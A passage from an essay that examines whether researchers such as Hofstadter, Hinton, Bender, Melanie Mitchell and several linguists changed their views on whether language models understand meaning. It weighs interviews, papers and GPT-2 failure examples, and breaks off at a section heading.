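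A few days before the column, The Atlantic published an essay in which Hofstadter attacked GPT-4. A reader had sent him the program's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The Decoder quotes him calling it "a travesty from top to bottom". *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023), a page of notes on the essay, quotes him saying that GPT-4's text had "zero authenticity" and that such models are "repellent and threatening to humanity".

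The interview and the essay are mostly compatible, although they differ so much that at least one commentator wondered whether the interview was a fake. Hofstadter was alarmed in both, but in the interview he talked mainly about where AI was heading, while in the essay he asked whether people should trust what it writes now. The essay's picture of a chatbot "chatting randomly away" is harder to reconcile with what he told Brooks about analogies, and he may not have had a settled view.

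### Hofstadter in 2025

In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked Hofstadter whether ChatGPT still scared him. Hofstadter said it did, along with the rest of today's AI, and that an explosion of machine intelligence was "very possible". Around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", on whether humanity's successors would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to make it 2033.

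These titles suggest that much of the change came long before ChatGPT, when Hofstadter brought the date forward by 400 years, though they aren't forecasts. He was also already afraid by then. Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her doctoral thesis on analogy under him, attended the 2014 meeting at Google and recalls him telling the engineers that he was terrified. He feared that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be too easy to produce. ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore account for less of his change of mind than the coverage in 2023 suggested.

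Also in 2025, Hofstadter replied to a reader who believed that language models had become conscious. The AI critic Gary Marcus reprinted the letter in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*. Hofstadter had received dozens of similar messages, and found nothing in the chatbots' side of the conversations that resembled "genuine thinking". He blamed such beliefs on the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people tend to see a mind behind a program's words. He wrote that being an "I" is about having experiences in the physical world, including suffering, joy, curiosity and the fear of death.

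The letter is about text in which chatbots discuss their own awareness, and Hofstadter noted that the chatbots had absorbed thousands of science-fiction stories about conscious robots. He withdrew nothing he had said about the speed of progress, but a program that has only processed text is nowhere close to meeting his standard for an "I". His forecasts changed enormously between 2022 and 2025, but his opinion of what the models write hardly changed. People who cite him as a sceptic who came to believe that language models understand rely mainly on Brooks's paraphrase.

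### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, also announced a change of mind in 2023, but not about whether networks can understand. He had believed in some form for decades that they can. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, he recalls arguing since the early 1980s that a word should be represented by a vector of neural activity, spread over many units that each detect some feature. Language models represent words in much this way.

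The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reports Hinton's prediction that computers would have "common sense" within a decade. The journalist Robert Wright's *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that language systems worked much better if they started with no linguistic knowledge. They ended up with lots of it, he added, "but it wasn't put in by people".

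Hinton made the argument for understanding most directly in November 2023, in a conversation with the writer Joshua Rothman for WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*. He said that a writer choosing the next word in a sentence draws on more or less everything they have ever learned, and that doing auto-complete properly therefore requires understanding how the world works. He told Rothman that he, too, was "just an auto-complete device". Bender and Koller would reject the argument, but it was consistent with what Hinton had been saying for years.

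In May 2023 Hinton left Google and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Fortune (2023) quotes the remark from an interview with MIT Technology Review. He now thought that AI was very close to human intelligence and would become much more intelligent than people. Sara Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that his age was another reason for leaving.

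In a 2020 interview, before he changed his mind, he said that AI needed a massive increase in scale, because the brain has about 100 trillion connections and GPT-3 had only 175 billion. He called the model a thousand times smaller than the brain, though by his own figures it was about 570 times smaller.

The reason he gave for the switch was that digital networks can share what they learn. Developers can run 10,000 copies of one network on different data. If all the copies start with the same connection strengths, or weights, w, and copy i works out an adjustment Δwᵢ, every copy can adopt

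w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n,

where n is the number of copies. Each copy then benefits from data that only the others have seen. People can't do this, because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's synapse strengths would be useless to another. They have to put what they know into words, which is far slower.

This is a good reason to think that machines could overtake people, but it doesn't explain why he changed his mind in 2023, since developers had been training networks this way for years. The new chatbots' performance presumably persuaded him that the advantage would soon matter. According to WNYC Studios, Rothman also recalls that Hinton used to think it would take perhaps 100 years to get to where AI is now. That is hard to reconcile with the 2015 prediction about common sense, unless he had shortened his estimate well before 2023.

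Hinton's case is a strong one by the standard for a reversal, but it concerns a forecast, as do his more recent statements. Fortune (2026) quotes him as expecting AI to close the gap with Albert Einstein within the next 20 years, though maybe not in the next few. He also became more worried about the danger of AI. A contributor to *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an online discussion, recalls an earlier interview in which he largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios. A person can change their mind about danger but not about understanding, because a system that understands nothing might still do great harm.

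### Donald Knuth and an open problem

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, had been stuck for several weeks on a problem about directed Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network of one-way links that visit every point exactly once. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) announced on 28 February that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved it. He was delighted, and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

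*Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, a post on the blog of the software company cusy, describes how Knuth gave ChatGPT 20 questions in April 2023. The answers included an invented chapter structure for a novel by Leon Uris, and Knuth concluded that the program was studying "how to fake it". The post also mentions that someone had to restart the 2026 session after random errors and keep reminding Claude to document its progress, and that Claude later seemed to get stuck.

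The result counts against the idea that these programs can only fake, because faking works when there is something to imitate and nobody checks. Nobody had published a solution to Knuth's problem for Claude to imitate, and Knuth was better able than almost anyone to check the one it found. He praised what the program can do, calling the result an advance in deduction and creative problem solving. But he did not write that Claude understands Hamiltonian cycles, or say what his revised opinions would be. He may still think he was right about the ChatGPT of 2023.

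### Changes of mind about what intelligence needs

Wright describes a change of mind that bears more directly on the dispute about meaning. When he first interviewed Hinton, for an article that appeared in early 1984, he assumed, like most people in AI, that a machine could use language skilfully only if people built the connection between words and meanings into it. In 2023 he reread the article, watched the 2018 lecture, and decided that he had got this exactly backwards. A language model develops its own system for representing what words mean by learning to predict text, without being given anything like a dictionary.

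Wright is a journalist, not a researcher. He doesn't quote a line from the 1984 article that states the assumption, but anyone can look the article up. If it supports his account, he meets the standard, and he is a rare example of someone who changed his mind about what a machine can learn from text. Bender and Koller would say that the old assumption was right and that the system he admires represents only form.

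Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, gives up an idea he took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when he was young, that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference. In his view, by 2026 AI did better than most people at most intellectual tasks defined well enough to judge, and nobody had needed to build in anything about self-reference. The models can discuss themselves, but that ability is a by-product of training.

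Aaronson gives a clear reason for changing his mind, but he describes his earlier belief from memory, with no date or text to check it against, so the timing and size of the change are uncertain. His argument also depends on what counts as self-reference. He doesn't count the fact that a model's output becomes part of its input, and someone who does could say that the builders put in a loop. Also, Hofstadter's Economist essay required a strange loop for consciousness, while Aaronson is writing about intelligence.

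Timothy Gowers's revised expectations about Ramsey theory have the same weakness, since he did not point to any earlier statement of them.

### The Quanta oral history

In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history of NLP, based on interviews with 19 people who work or used to work in the field. Several remember being wrong. Christopher Potts, the Stanford linguist whose group wrote about machine understanding in 2021, gives the clearest account. When someone in his research group got early access to GPT-3 in 2020, Potts planned to give it logic questions and watch it fail. He wanted to show his colleagues that it was "a party trick" and had merely memorized the things that impressed them. After several attempts, he had to admit to the group that it was much more than that.

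Potts had a definite expectation, ran the test himself, and reported the result to people who could remember it, which makes his account better evidence than most of the others. But the result was about GPT-3's ability. If GPT-3 could answer logic questions that Potts had chosen to expose its limits, it had done more than memorize, and that is compatible with almost any view of meaning. A year later, his group still left open whether such models could ever understand language.

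Others recall dismissing the Transformer when Google researchers introduced it in 2017. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, was on a team that agreed it was "clearly just a flash in the pan". Ray Mooney of the University of Texas thought it was interesting but not an immediate breakthrough. His former student Nazneen Rajani independently remembers his lack of enthusiasm, and says the students thought they might be seeing a turning point. Their agreement about Mooney's reaction is some protection against faulty memory, though both were speaking eight years later.

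Mooney revised his forecast without revising the opinion behind it. He still thinks that the Transformer is conceptually the wrong model of how to process language. He changed his forecast because he hadn't realized that such a model could do amazing things if someone trained it on enough data.

Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, remembers answering the 2022 Metasurvey at a conference and thinking that the people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence sounded like "nutcases". He dismissed them, and then "ChatGPT comes out". He does not say that the believers were right, or say what changed.

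Some interviewees say they changed their minds more slowly. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, used to check the results that people submitted to a public ranking of language programs. He noticed that improvements increasingly came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that Transformers would need new breakthroughs to get much better than BERT, but he became convinced that scale would take them a long way. His account may be better evidence than Potts's because it draws on many results rather than an afternoon with one program.

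Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist at Princeton, was surprised by a ChatGPT imitation of her own writing. A student showed her a paper with her name on it and asked her to explain a few points. Everything in it looked like something she would write. Then the student burst out laughing and told her that ChatGPT had written it. Hofstadter had the opposite reaction to GPT-4's imitation of him. The programs were different, but Fellbaum was also leafing through the paper ten minutes before a class, while Hofstadter read his imitation closely enough to write an essay about it.

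The interviews also show how people's descriptions of their own work can change. Julian Michael now calls his 2020 essay on the octopus test a "takedown", and says that anyone who reads between the lines will find him "eviscerating" Bender and Koller's paper. He also says that he worked hard to represent them fairly, and had Bender check a draft. The essay reads as a long and patient attempt to clarify their argument, and is much less harsh than the interview alone would suggest. For the other interviewees' private opinions from 2017 or 2020, there is usually no document to compare with what they say now.

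Quanta Magazine presents the history as a series of moments, including "dawning realizations" and one "existential crisis". Chris Callison-Burch had the crisis when he tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his students' dissertations and felt that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. A sudden shock makes a better story than a gradual change, and a much better one than no change. The magazine did include people who weren't persuaded. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, does not think anyone has solved the problem of language, and Bender considers chatbots a dead end. But the editors also cut the conversations for length, which may have removed hesitations and qualifications.

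Researchers can also become more critical. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, was excited in 2020 because about two-thirds of the common-sense knowledge she got from GPT-3 was good, compared with almost none from GPT-2. In late 2023 she published a paper on how badly the latest GPT models multiplied three- and four-digit numbers, and some colleagues reacted as if she had "hurt their baby". She found herself in the role of the naysayer even though she hadn't reversed her view, since a model can be good at common sense and bad at multiplication.

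### Twenty-six anonymous interviews

Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those months, so the researchers were describing their reactions almost as they had them. The interviewers asked how the field had changed over each person's career, not whether language models understand, and comments about the models came up along the way.

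Many interviewees described a cycle in which someone publishes a promising method and others rush to apply it to every task they can think of. When the easy gains run out, people start to study the method's flaws, and eventually one of them finds something new. A researcher who had seen several of these cycles had a sensible reason in 2017 to say the Transformer wouldn't last, because most new methods hadn't.

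The researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues disagreed about whether scaling just repeated an earlier pattern in the field. Some described it as a reliable and fairly easy recipe, and one called it "a bad way to achieve our goals", useful mainly for finding out what is possible. A minority thought that something had changed. One said that larger models used to bring diminishing returns but now brought new abilities as well. Many interviewees talked about how much other people valued scale, but few valued it highly themselves as a research contribution. Similarly, respondents to the Metasurvey greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling.

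Some interviewees talked about "solving NLP", and one said that classification, the task of sorting texts into categories, "was solved" by 2020. The interviewers then asked what it meant to solve a problem, a kind of follow-up that few journalists' accounts show. Most people hedged, saying that a program could solve a particular dataset or test but that a whole problem was rarely or never solved. Without that question, readers might have mistaken remarks about test scores for a belief that machines had mastered language.

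The interviews are anonymous, so nobody can compare them with what the same people published earlier, and none of the 26 can count as a documented reversal. But people also have less to gain from a dramatic story when they are unnamed. The sample is small and far from random. Gururaja and colleagues chose people partly on the recommendation of earlier interviewees, and nearly all of them worked in North America or elsewhere in the West. Even if all 26 people and all 19 of Quanta's interviewees had changed their minds, they would be less than 1% of the active authors whom the Metasurvey's organizers counted.

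Every interviewee had also published at least three papers in the field or a neighbouring one, and Gururaja and colleagues warn that the sample represents people who had succeeded and stayed. One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them. Some of those linguists may have disagreed with the field's new direction as strongly as anyone, but studies of this kind rarely include them.

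## Researchers who kept their position

Other researchers have watched the same models improve and still say much the same things as they did in 2020 or 2021. Whether that is principled or stubborn depends on what they had claimed. Someone who said only that a program trained on text has no intention to communicate doesn't have to retract that when the program proves a theorem, but someone who said that such a program could never learn grammar does have a claim to retract. Some sceptics have made both kinds of claim.

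### What the stochastic parrots paper said about meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. The paper is mostly about whether language models can be too big, not about meaning. Its main concerns are the energy and money that training consumes, and the use of huge, poorly documented collections of internet text, which overrepresent dominant viewpoints and can harm marginalized people. These arguments would apply equally to a model that understood every word, since it could still waste electricity and repeat the prejudices in its training text.

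Bender and colleagues devote only a short passage to their argument about meaning. They describe a language model as stringing together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean. They say the resulting text is not based on any intention to communicate, any model of the world, or any model of what the reader is thinking.

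Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, goes through this passage sentence by sentence. The claim about intention comes from the octopus test, and no test score bears on it directly. The claim about a model of the world sounds much more like something an experiment could refute. Salvaggio defends it on the grounds that the text reflects at most a closed world of training data. A chatbot can now look up whether a train has left, but it receives the timetable as more text, so Salvaggio thinks little has changed about meaning. Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader the hardest to accept, because companies use people's ratings to fit their models' answers to an imagined reader.

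Bender and colleagues justify all this by saying that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio admits that this is easy to rebut, since much of the internet consists of people doing exactly that. A defender has to reply that the data contains people's words but not the intentions behind them. Salvaggio's comparison is that "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic". This repeats the meaning-from-form argument and has the same weakness, since people's intentions may leave traces in what they write.

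Salvaggio's version of the idea is that language models produce fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability. Salvaggio makes no claim here about models of the world, so this version is easier to defend than the original. Salvaggio also complains of growing disorientation about the difference between the paper's claims and what people say about them.

### Bender and Margaret Mitchell in 2026

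Margaret Mitchell, whom the 2021 paper lists as Shmargaret Shmitchell, posted an update titled "No, 'AI' is not a Stochastic Parrot" in March 2026. Her coauthor Bender posted another, "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", in May.

Mitchell's title is compatible with every claim in the 2021 paper, although it sounds like a retraction. The paper applied the phrase to language models, while "AI" also covers chess programs and face recognition, and a chatbot of 2026 combines a language model with search and other software. Salvaggio, who reads the passage sympathetically, cites Mitchell's post often and recommends reading it first, which would be a little odd if Mitchell had disowned the paper. This evidence is too weak to count Mitchell as having either reversed or merely restated her position.

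Bender is much easier to classify, because she set out her position elsewhere in the same year. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), finished in January and published in June, compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. ELIZA could turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping the pronouns and adding a stock phrase. Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realize that ELIZA understood nothing, and he was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Bender grants that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex and learn from text instead of following handwritten rules, but she writes that "at a fundamental level" they too manipulate only linguistic form.

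Bender also explains why this is hard to believe when you use a language model. Words don't contain their meaning, so readers have to work out what the writer, given their knowledge and beliefs, must have been trying to convey. This means imagining a mind behind the text, which people do reflexively, even when a machine produced it. Bender suggests that when a model seems to reason, it is still only modelling which words tend to follow which, and people interpret the result as reasoning.

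People's tendency to imagine a mind behind text is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot understands, but it doesn't show that the impression is wrong. People imagine minds behind each other's letters in the same way, and they are right to. The comparison with ELIZA is also limited, because anyone who reads ELIZA's rules knows everything about how it works, while researchers who look inside language models keep finding things that nobody programmed into them.

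In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture from February, Bender (2026) repeats the 2020 argument almost point for point.

### Melanie Mitchell and the demand for better tests

Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, has been a different kind of sceptic. In 2023 she and David Krakauer, a colleague at the Santa Fe Institute, published a paper describing one camp that thought large language models truly understand language and another that thought the models could not, because they have no experience of the world that language describes. Mitchell and Krakauer joined neither camp and called for better tests.

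Mitchell's expectations had changed by the time Quanta Magazine published its interview with her in August 2026. Asked what had surprised her, she said that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get this far. The interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, then read out what she had told him about five years earlier, that machines could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they had trained on. The example had been a program that played an Atari game superbly but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels.

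Mitchell replied that the Atari program was not a language model. She said language models train on so much data that in some sense they don't have to transfer anything, and she did not know how to talk about transfer in a field like mathematics, where the training data may contain nearly everything. The reply is fair, but it means that language models can't get credit for passing the test that the Atari program was faulted for failing, because nobody could show that a problem was really unfamiliar to them.

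Mitchell did give the models credit for the unit distance problem, which a model had resolved by combining two areas of mathematics. "I consider that creative," she said. The result also reminded her of EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote decades ago, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred. Most of its results were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Mitchell wanted to know how many wrong paths the new model had tried and how it had identified the right one.

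When Strogatz asked what would count as evidence of understanding, she said she wasn't sure there was a single notion of real understanding. A philosopher had recently distinguished 25 types in a talk at her institute. She and her collaborators now study separate dimensions of understanding. For example, a model may write a coherent short story and then fail in strange ways when asked about it. Deep understanding might just be understanding along many dimensions at once, rather than something a model either has or lacks.

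Mitchell still demands better experiments. Her six principles are to be aware of one's own tendency to see human qualities in the machine, run control experiments, vary the test items, look inside the system, distinguish what it does on a test from what it is able to do, and study its failures. Her favourite warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner or if the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse was reading people's faces. Mitchell described a similar case in AI, in which a system answered questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers withheld the diagrams.

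Clever Hans is a better warning about standard tests than about research. One of Pfungst's controls was to use questioners who didn't know the answer, and nobody knows the answer to an unsolved problem. The unit distance result therefore can't be a trick of that kind, though it might still depend on an ability that works only in mathematics. Mitchell made this point, noting that Deep Blue's victory at chess had not led to much in other fields. She was speaking in July, before the results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, but those are also in mathematics, so they don't show that the ability extends to other fields.

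She has revised her forecast and refined her question, but she has not reversed her position on understanding. She still thinks these systems work in ways quite unlike a human mind.

### An argument among linguists

Linguists have also disputed whether language models can teach them anything about language. In the summer of 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a long article on the question, with 25 commentaries and a reply. In the article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) imagine Norm, a theoretical linguist, and Claudette, an engineer, having lunch in 1968 and again in 2025. By the second lunch, Claudette has machines that can talk, and they don't obviously draw on Norm's theories. Futrell and Mahowald say that the machines don't make those theories obsolete, but that linguists can't ignore the machines.

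They begin with an argument Noam Chomsky made in 1957. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsensical but grammatical, and reversing the words makes it ungrammatical. Chomsky reasoned that neither sequence had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds. Linguists long took this to show that nobody could learn grammar from statistics.

Rare words lower a sentence's probability even when its grammar is correct. GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵ and the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" about 2⁻⁴⁹, which makes the ungrammatical sentence about 64 times as likely. This seems to support Chomsky, but the difference arises because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare. To isolate the grammar, researchers compare sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys to the cabinet are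 on the table" and the same sentence with "is". A program that used only the previous word or two might give "is" a higher probability because the verb follows "cabinet". GPT-2 gives the correct verb a higher probability in all but a few such cases.

In *Large language models have learned to use language*, the psychologist Lupyan (2025) goes further than Futrell and Mahowald. Some critics had faulted the models for being unable to draw a sentence's structure in the form Chomsky's theory prescribes. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't do this either, yet uses language very well. In his view, using language is what counts, and the models can do that.

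Lupyan also reports an informal experiment based on Chomsky's example. He asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. The participants then rated how meaningful each other's and GPT-5's sentences were, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. GPT-5 wrote sentences like "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", and a person wrote "Burpy trees monkey in mountain poodle". Neither the ratings nor the guesses differed detectably between GPT-5's sentences and people's. In both cases the t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) was below 1, and researchers usually look for about 2.

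This result doesn't show that people and GPT-5 were equally good, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference and Lupyan doesn't say how many participants or sentences there were. The task also may not require a grasp of meaning. A program that had only data on which words rarely occur together could do quite well by combining them.

His remarks on training may be more important. Models that have only learned to predict text can write an implausible sentence, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggle to write a meaningless one. They seem to learn to do this after a little further training on ordinary instructions and answers, with no examples of grammatical judgments. If that holds up, it is some evidence against Schüle's view that such training leaves a model's grasp of meaning unchanged.

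Lupyan is less convincing when he asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are "credulous dolts" who can't tell competent language from parroting. Bender would answer that they are ordinary people, like Weizenbaum's secretary. The number of people who share an impression is little evidence of whether it is correct.

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call language models useless for linguistics in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They argue that human language is a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, and that these structures determine meaning. Language models calculate probabilities over strings of words, which the researchers consider nothing new because the Russian mathematician Markov did the same for the letters of a Pushkin poem in 1913. Children learn from very little input, and a human brain uses about 20 watts, while one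 company's data centre draws 70 megawatts to run 100,000 chips.

Bolhuis and colleagues' most specific argument concerns impossible languages, which follow rules that no human language has, such as putting the word for "not" at a fixed position in every sentence. Brain scans suggest that people process such rules differently from real grammar. The researchers argue that if language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, the models provide no evidence about how children learn.

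The evidence on whether models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones is mixed. A 2024 study by a group that included Futrell and Mahowald found that models learned every impossible version of English less well than English. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the hardest version consisted of randomly shuffled words and was not a language, and that the other differences were small or had nothing to do with language. They cite two later studies in which models did as well on backward English as on normal English. Futrell and Mahowald answer that in one of the brain-scan experiments Bolhuis and colleagues rely on, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one.

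Even if Bolhuis and colleagues are right about impossible languages, it wouldn't follow that the models fail to understand English. A learner that could also master languages no child could learn might still understand English perfectly well. In a milder commentary, *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) considers language models good tools but not good models of the mind, which also doesn't imply that they fail to understand. Resnik imagines aliens who learn a human language by reading everything ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours, but these aliens may well understand what they read.

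Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that studying such aliens would still teach us a great deal. Sharks hunt by sensing electricity and dolphins by sonar, but dolphin scientists who could suddenly study sharks would learn a lot about hunting. Futrell and Mahowald also address the 70 megawatts, noting that many of the models linguists train themselves cost about 36 cents in electricity.

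They argue mainly against an inference they call the String Statistics Strawman. It holds that language has rich structure, that the models learn from strings, and that Chomsky showed string statistics can't capture that structure, so the models can't have learned language. They object to the last step. People learn to speak from sounds, but nobody concludes that people can represent only sounds. They compare judging today's models by the crude ones Chomsky had in mind to citing the Wright brothers' flights as proof that jets can't cross the Atlantic.

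Futrell and Mahowald also find it "hard to maintain" that the best models do not understand language at all, given the long, coherent conversations people can now have with them, even if the models understand it differently from people. This argument is based on what the models can do, and Bender would reject it for the same reason as Lupyan's. Futrell and Mahowald call their position a middle ground, but two of the commentators, Rawski and Heinz, read it differently, writing that "Claudette is inviting Norm for dinner, and Norm is on the menu."

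### The Nature comment and Bender's objection

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics in philosophy, linguistics and data science, made the boldest claim on the other side. Their Nature comment of 2 February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

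According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, they start by removing requirements that people don't meet either. A generally intelligent machine need not know everything or avoid all mistakes, since no person does, and it need not work like a brain. They then propose three levels of evidence. The lowest requires adequate conversation. In a test in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert level requires gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level work in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that the best models had reached the first two levels. After the mathematical results of the following months, a defender could argue that models had reached the superhuman level too, at least in that field.

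This claim is about intelligence, which the four define by breadth and depth of ability. The four do not directly claim that the models understand, but they do reject the view that the models are stochastic parrots. According to Johnson, they take that view to mean that models only recombine patterns without understanding and "therefore must fail on truly new problems". The 2021 passage on meaning contains no such prediction.

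Some critics say that a machine without a body can't be intelligent. The comment counters with the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. Bender objected in her lecture eight days later, grouping the comment with a 2021 blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas that likened language models to Deafblind people. She complained that such writers use disabled people's experience to make machines seem human. Since they can't show that a language model has an inner life or relationships, she argued, the comparison only likens disabled people, because of their disability, to something that is not human.

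This is a serious moral objection to the 2021 comparison, but it applies less well to the Hawking example. The comment uses Hawking only to show that intelligence doesn't require the ability to move and speak normally, and he doesn't have to resemble a language model for that. A better reply is that Hawking could see and hear, and had grown up walking and talking before he fell ill. His case is therefore evidence that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but not that it could develop without a body. Neither point addresses the three levels of evidence, which are the main part of the argument.

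### Is it consistent to hold firm?

There is a good case that Bender has been consistent. She and her co-authors warned in 2021 that machine text would mislead people, which it could hardly do unless it was convincing. They never said the text would be bad, and their argument would lead one to expect it to improve. In 2026 she still defines understanding as she did in 2020, as recovering a communicative intent from words. A model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an astonishing achievement, but it is an attempt to tell somebody something only if the model intended it as one. If Bender thinks such evidence is irrelevant to her claim, she is right not to change the claim because of it.

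Futrell and Mahowald accept that a simple text predictor may have no goals or intentions, but they point out that an AI agent may need goals for tasks such as helping a user write code. If researchers found states inside an agent that functioned as intentions, Bender would have to explain why those states weren't enough. Such a finding would challenge her position in a way that more theorems would not.

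Among the sceptics, the case is strongest against the linguists. Futrell and Mahowald recall a 2015 review in which Everaert and colleagues held that statistical approaches would be fundamentally unable to tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?", unless someone built in the right formal structures. In a 2011 paper, Berwick and colleagues doubted that recurrent networks, a forerunner of the Transformer, could ever do much better than programs that consider two words at a time. Both groups were predicting what such systems could learn, and experiments have since found that neural networks do learn to track long-distance relations of the general kind in Everaert's example.

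Bolhuis co-wrote the 2015 review. His 2025 commentary cites it for the theory of hierarchical structure, but not for the prediction. The commentary criticizes the models for needing so much data and power, for learning in different stages from children, and for learning impossible languages. Those may be good objections, and he can still say that no statistical learner would succeed with only as much data as a child gets. But the conclusion is still "never", even though one of the reasons for it has failed.

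"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is also vulnerable where it denies that a language model's text has a basis in "any model of the world". When Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its moves changed to fit. An Othello board is a very small world, and the network was not trained on language, but the word "any" makes the paper's claim a strong one. Salvaggio's narrower version may be the claim the paper should have made.

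There is also a problem with dismissing performance altogether. Suppose that a sceptic is 80% sure that a model has no grasp of meaning, and thinks it has a 10% chance of passing some test if that is true and a 60% chance if it is false. If the model passes, the probability that it has no grasp of meaning should fall to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.4.

A sceptic can avoid this by saying that the model was equally likely to pass either way, which keeps the figure at 80%. But then a failure would not have been evidence either. Bender and Koller printed GPT-2's useless advice about the bear because they thought it illustrated their point. Anyone who presents such failures as support for their view also has to count later successes against it.

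Bender's 2026 article still ties understanding to working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Her example is "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence", which she compares with a version that replaces "feared" with "advocated". A translator into French must choose a pronoun for "they", which probably means the police in the first version and the protestors in the second. Bender writes that, in the general case, working this out requires understanding the text and knowing something about society. She adds that a program can approximate it from surface patterns, so she would not have to change her mind even if a model got every such sentence right.

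## Failures offered as proof, and how later models did

Many arguments about understanding include a foolish answer from a language model. By itself, the example shows only how one program responded to one piece of text. If the person who publishes it blames something that later models will share, such as having learned only from text, they are also predicting that those models will fail at similar questions. Anyone can check that prediction by asking the later models.

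### A bear, some sticks and a sum

Bender and Koller tested their octopus argument on GPT-2 in December 2019 and printed the results in appendices to their 2020 paper. They used a 774-million-parameter version, about half the size of the largest GPT-2. In their prompt, a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and he has only some sticks, and a survivalist begins to answer. The appendices give the first five continuations. In one, Robinson should punch the bear, run to the store, and later give the bear all the sticks. In another, he should strap the sticks to his chest and run. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks, but not what the prompt meant.

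Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five continuations gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into dialogue. The pair wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. This is the clearest prediction in their paper, because nobody disputes the right answer, and GPT-3 disproved it within months. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text, and it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly when given a few worked examples.

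GPT-3's correct sums don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. The learner in Merrill and colleagues' language of sums sorts sums correctly without any information that they involve quantities, and Bender and Koller could say the same of GPT-3. But if so, they were wrong to think that arithmetic would reveal the lack of meaning.

The bear example is harder to score. Three of GPT-2's five continuations told Robinson to run, which rangers advise against. Current chatbots readily give the standard advice, but they have all had training beyond text prediction, so their success doesn't test a claim about pure language models. Bender and Koller also noticed how much the wording mattered. They got the best answers when the characters were Robinson and the survivalist. When they replaced the survivalist with the film hero Crocodile Dundee, he advised Robinson to hug the bear and die.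 A program that continues text has to infer what kind of text it is, and advice in a comedy doesn't have to be good.

### Marcus and Davis's prompts, and a rerun

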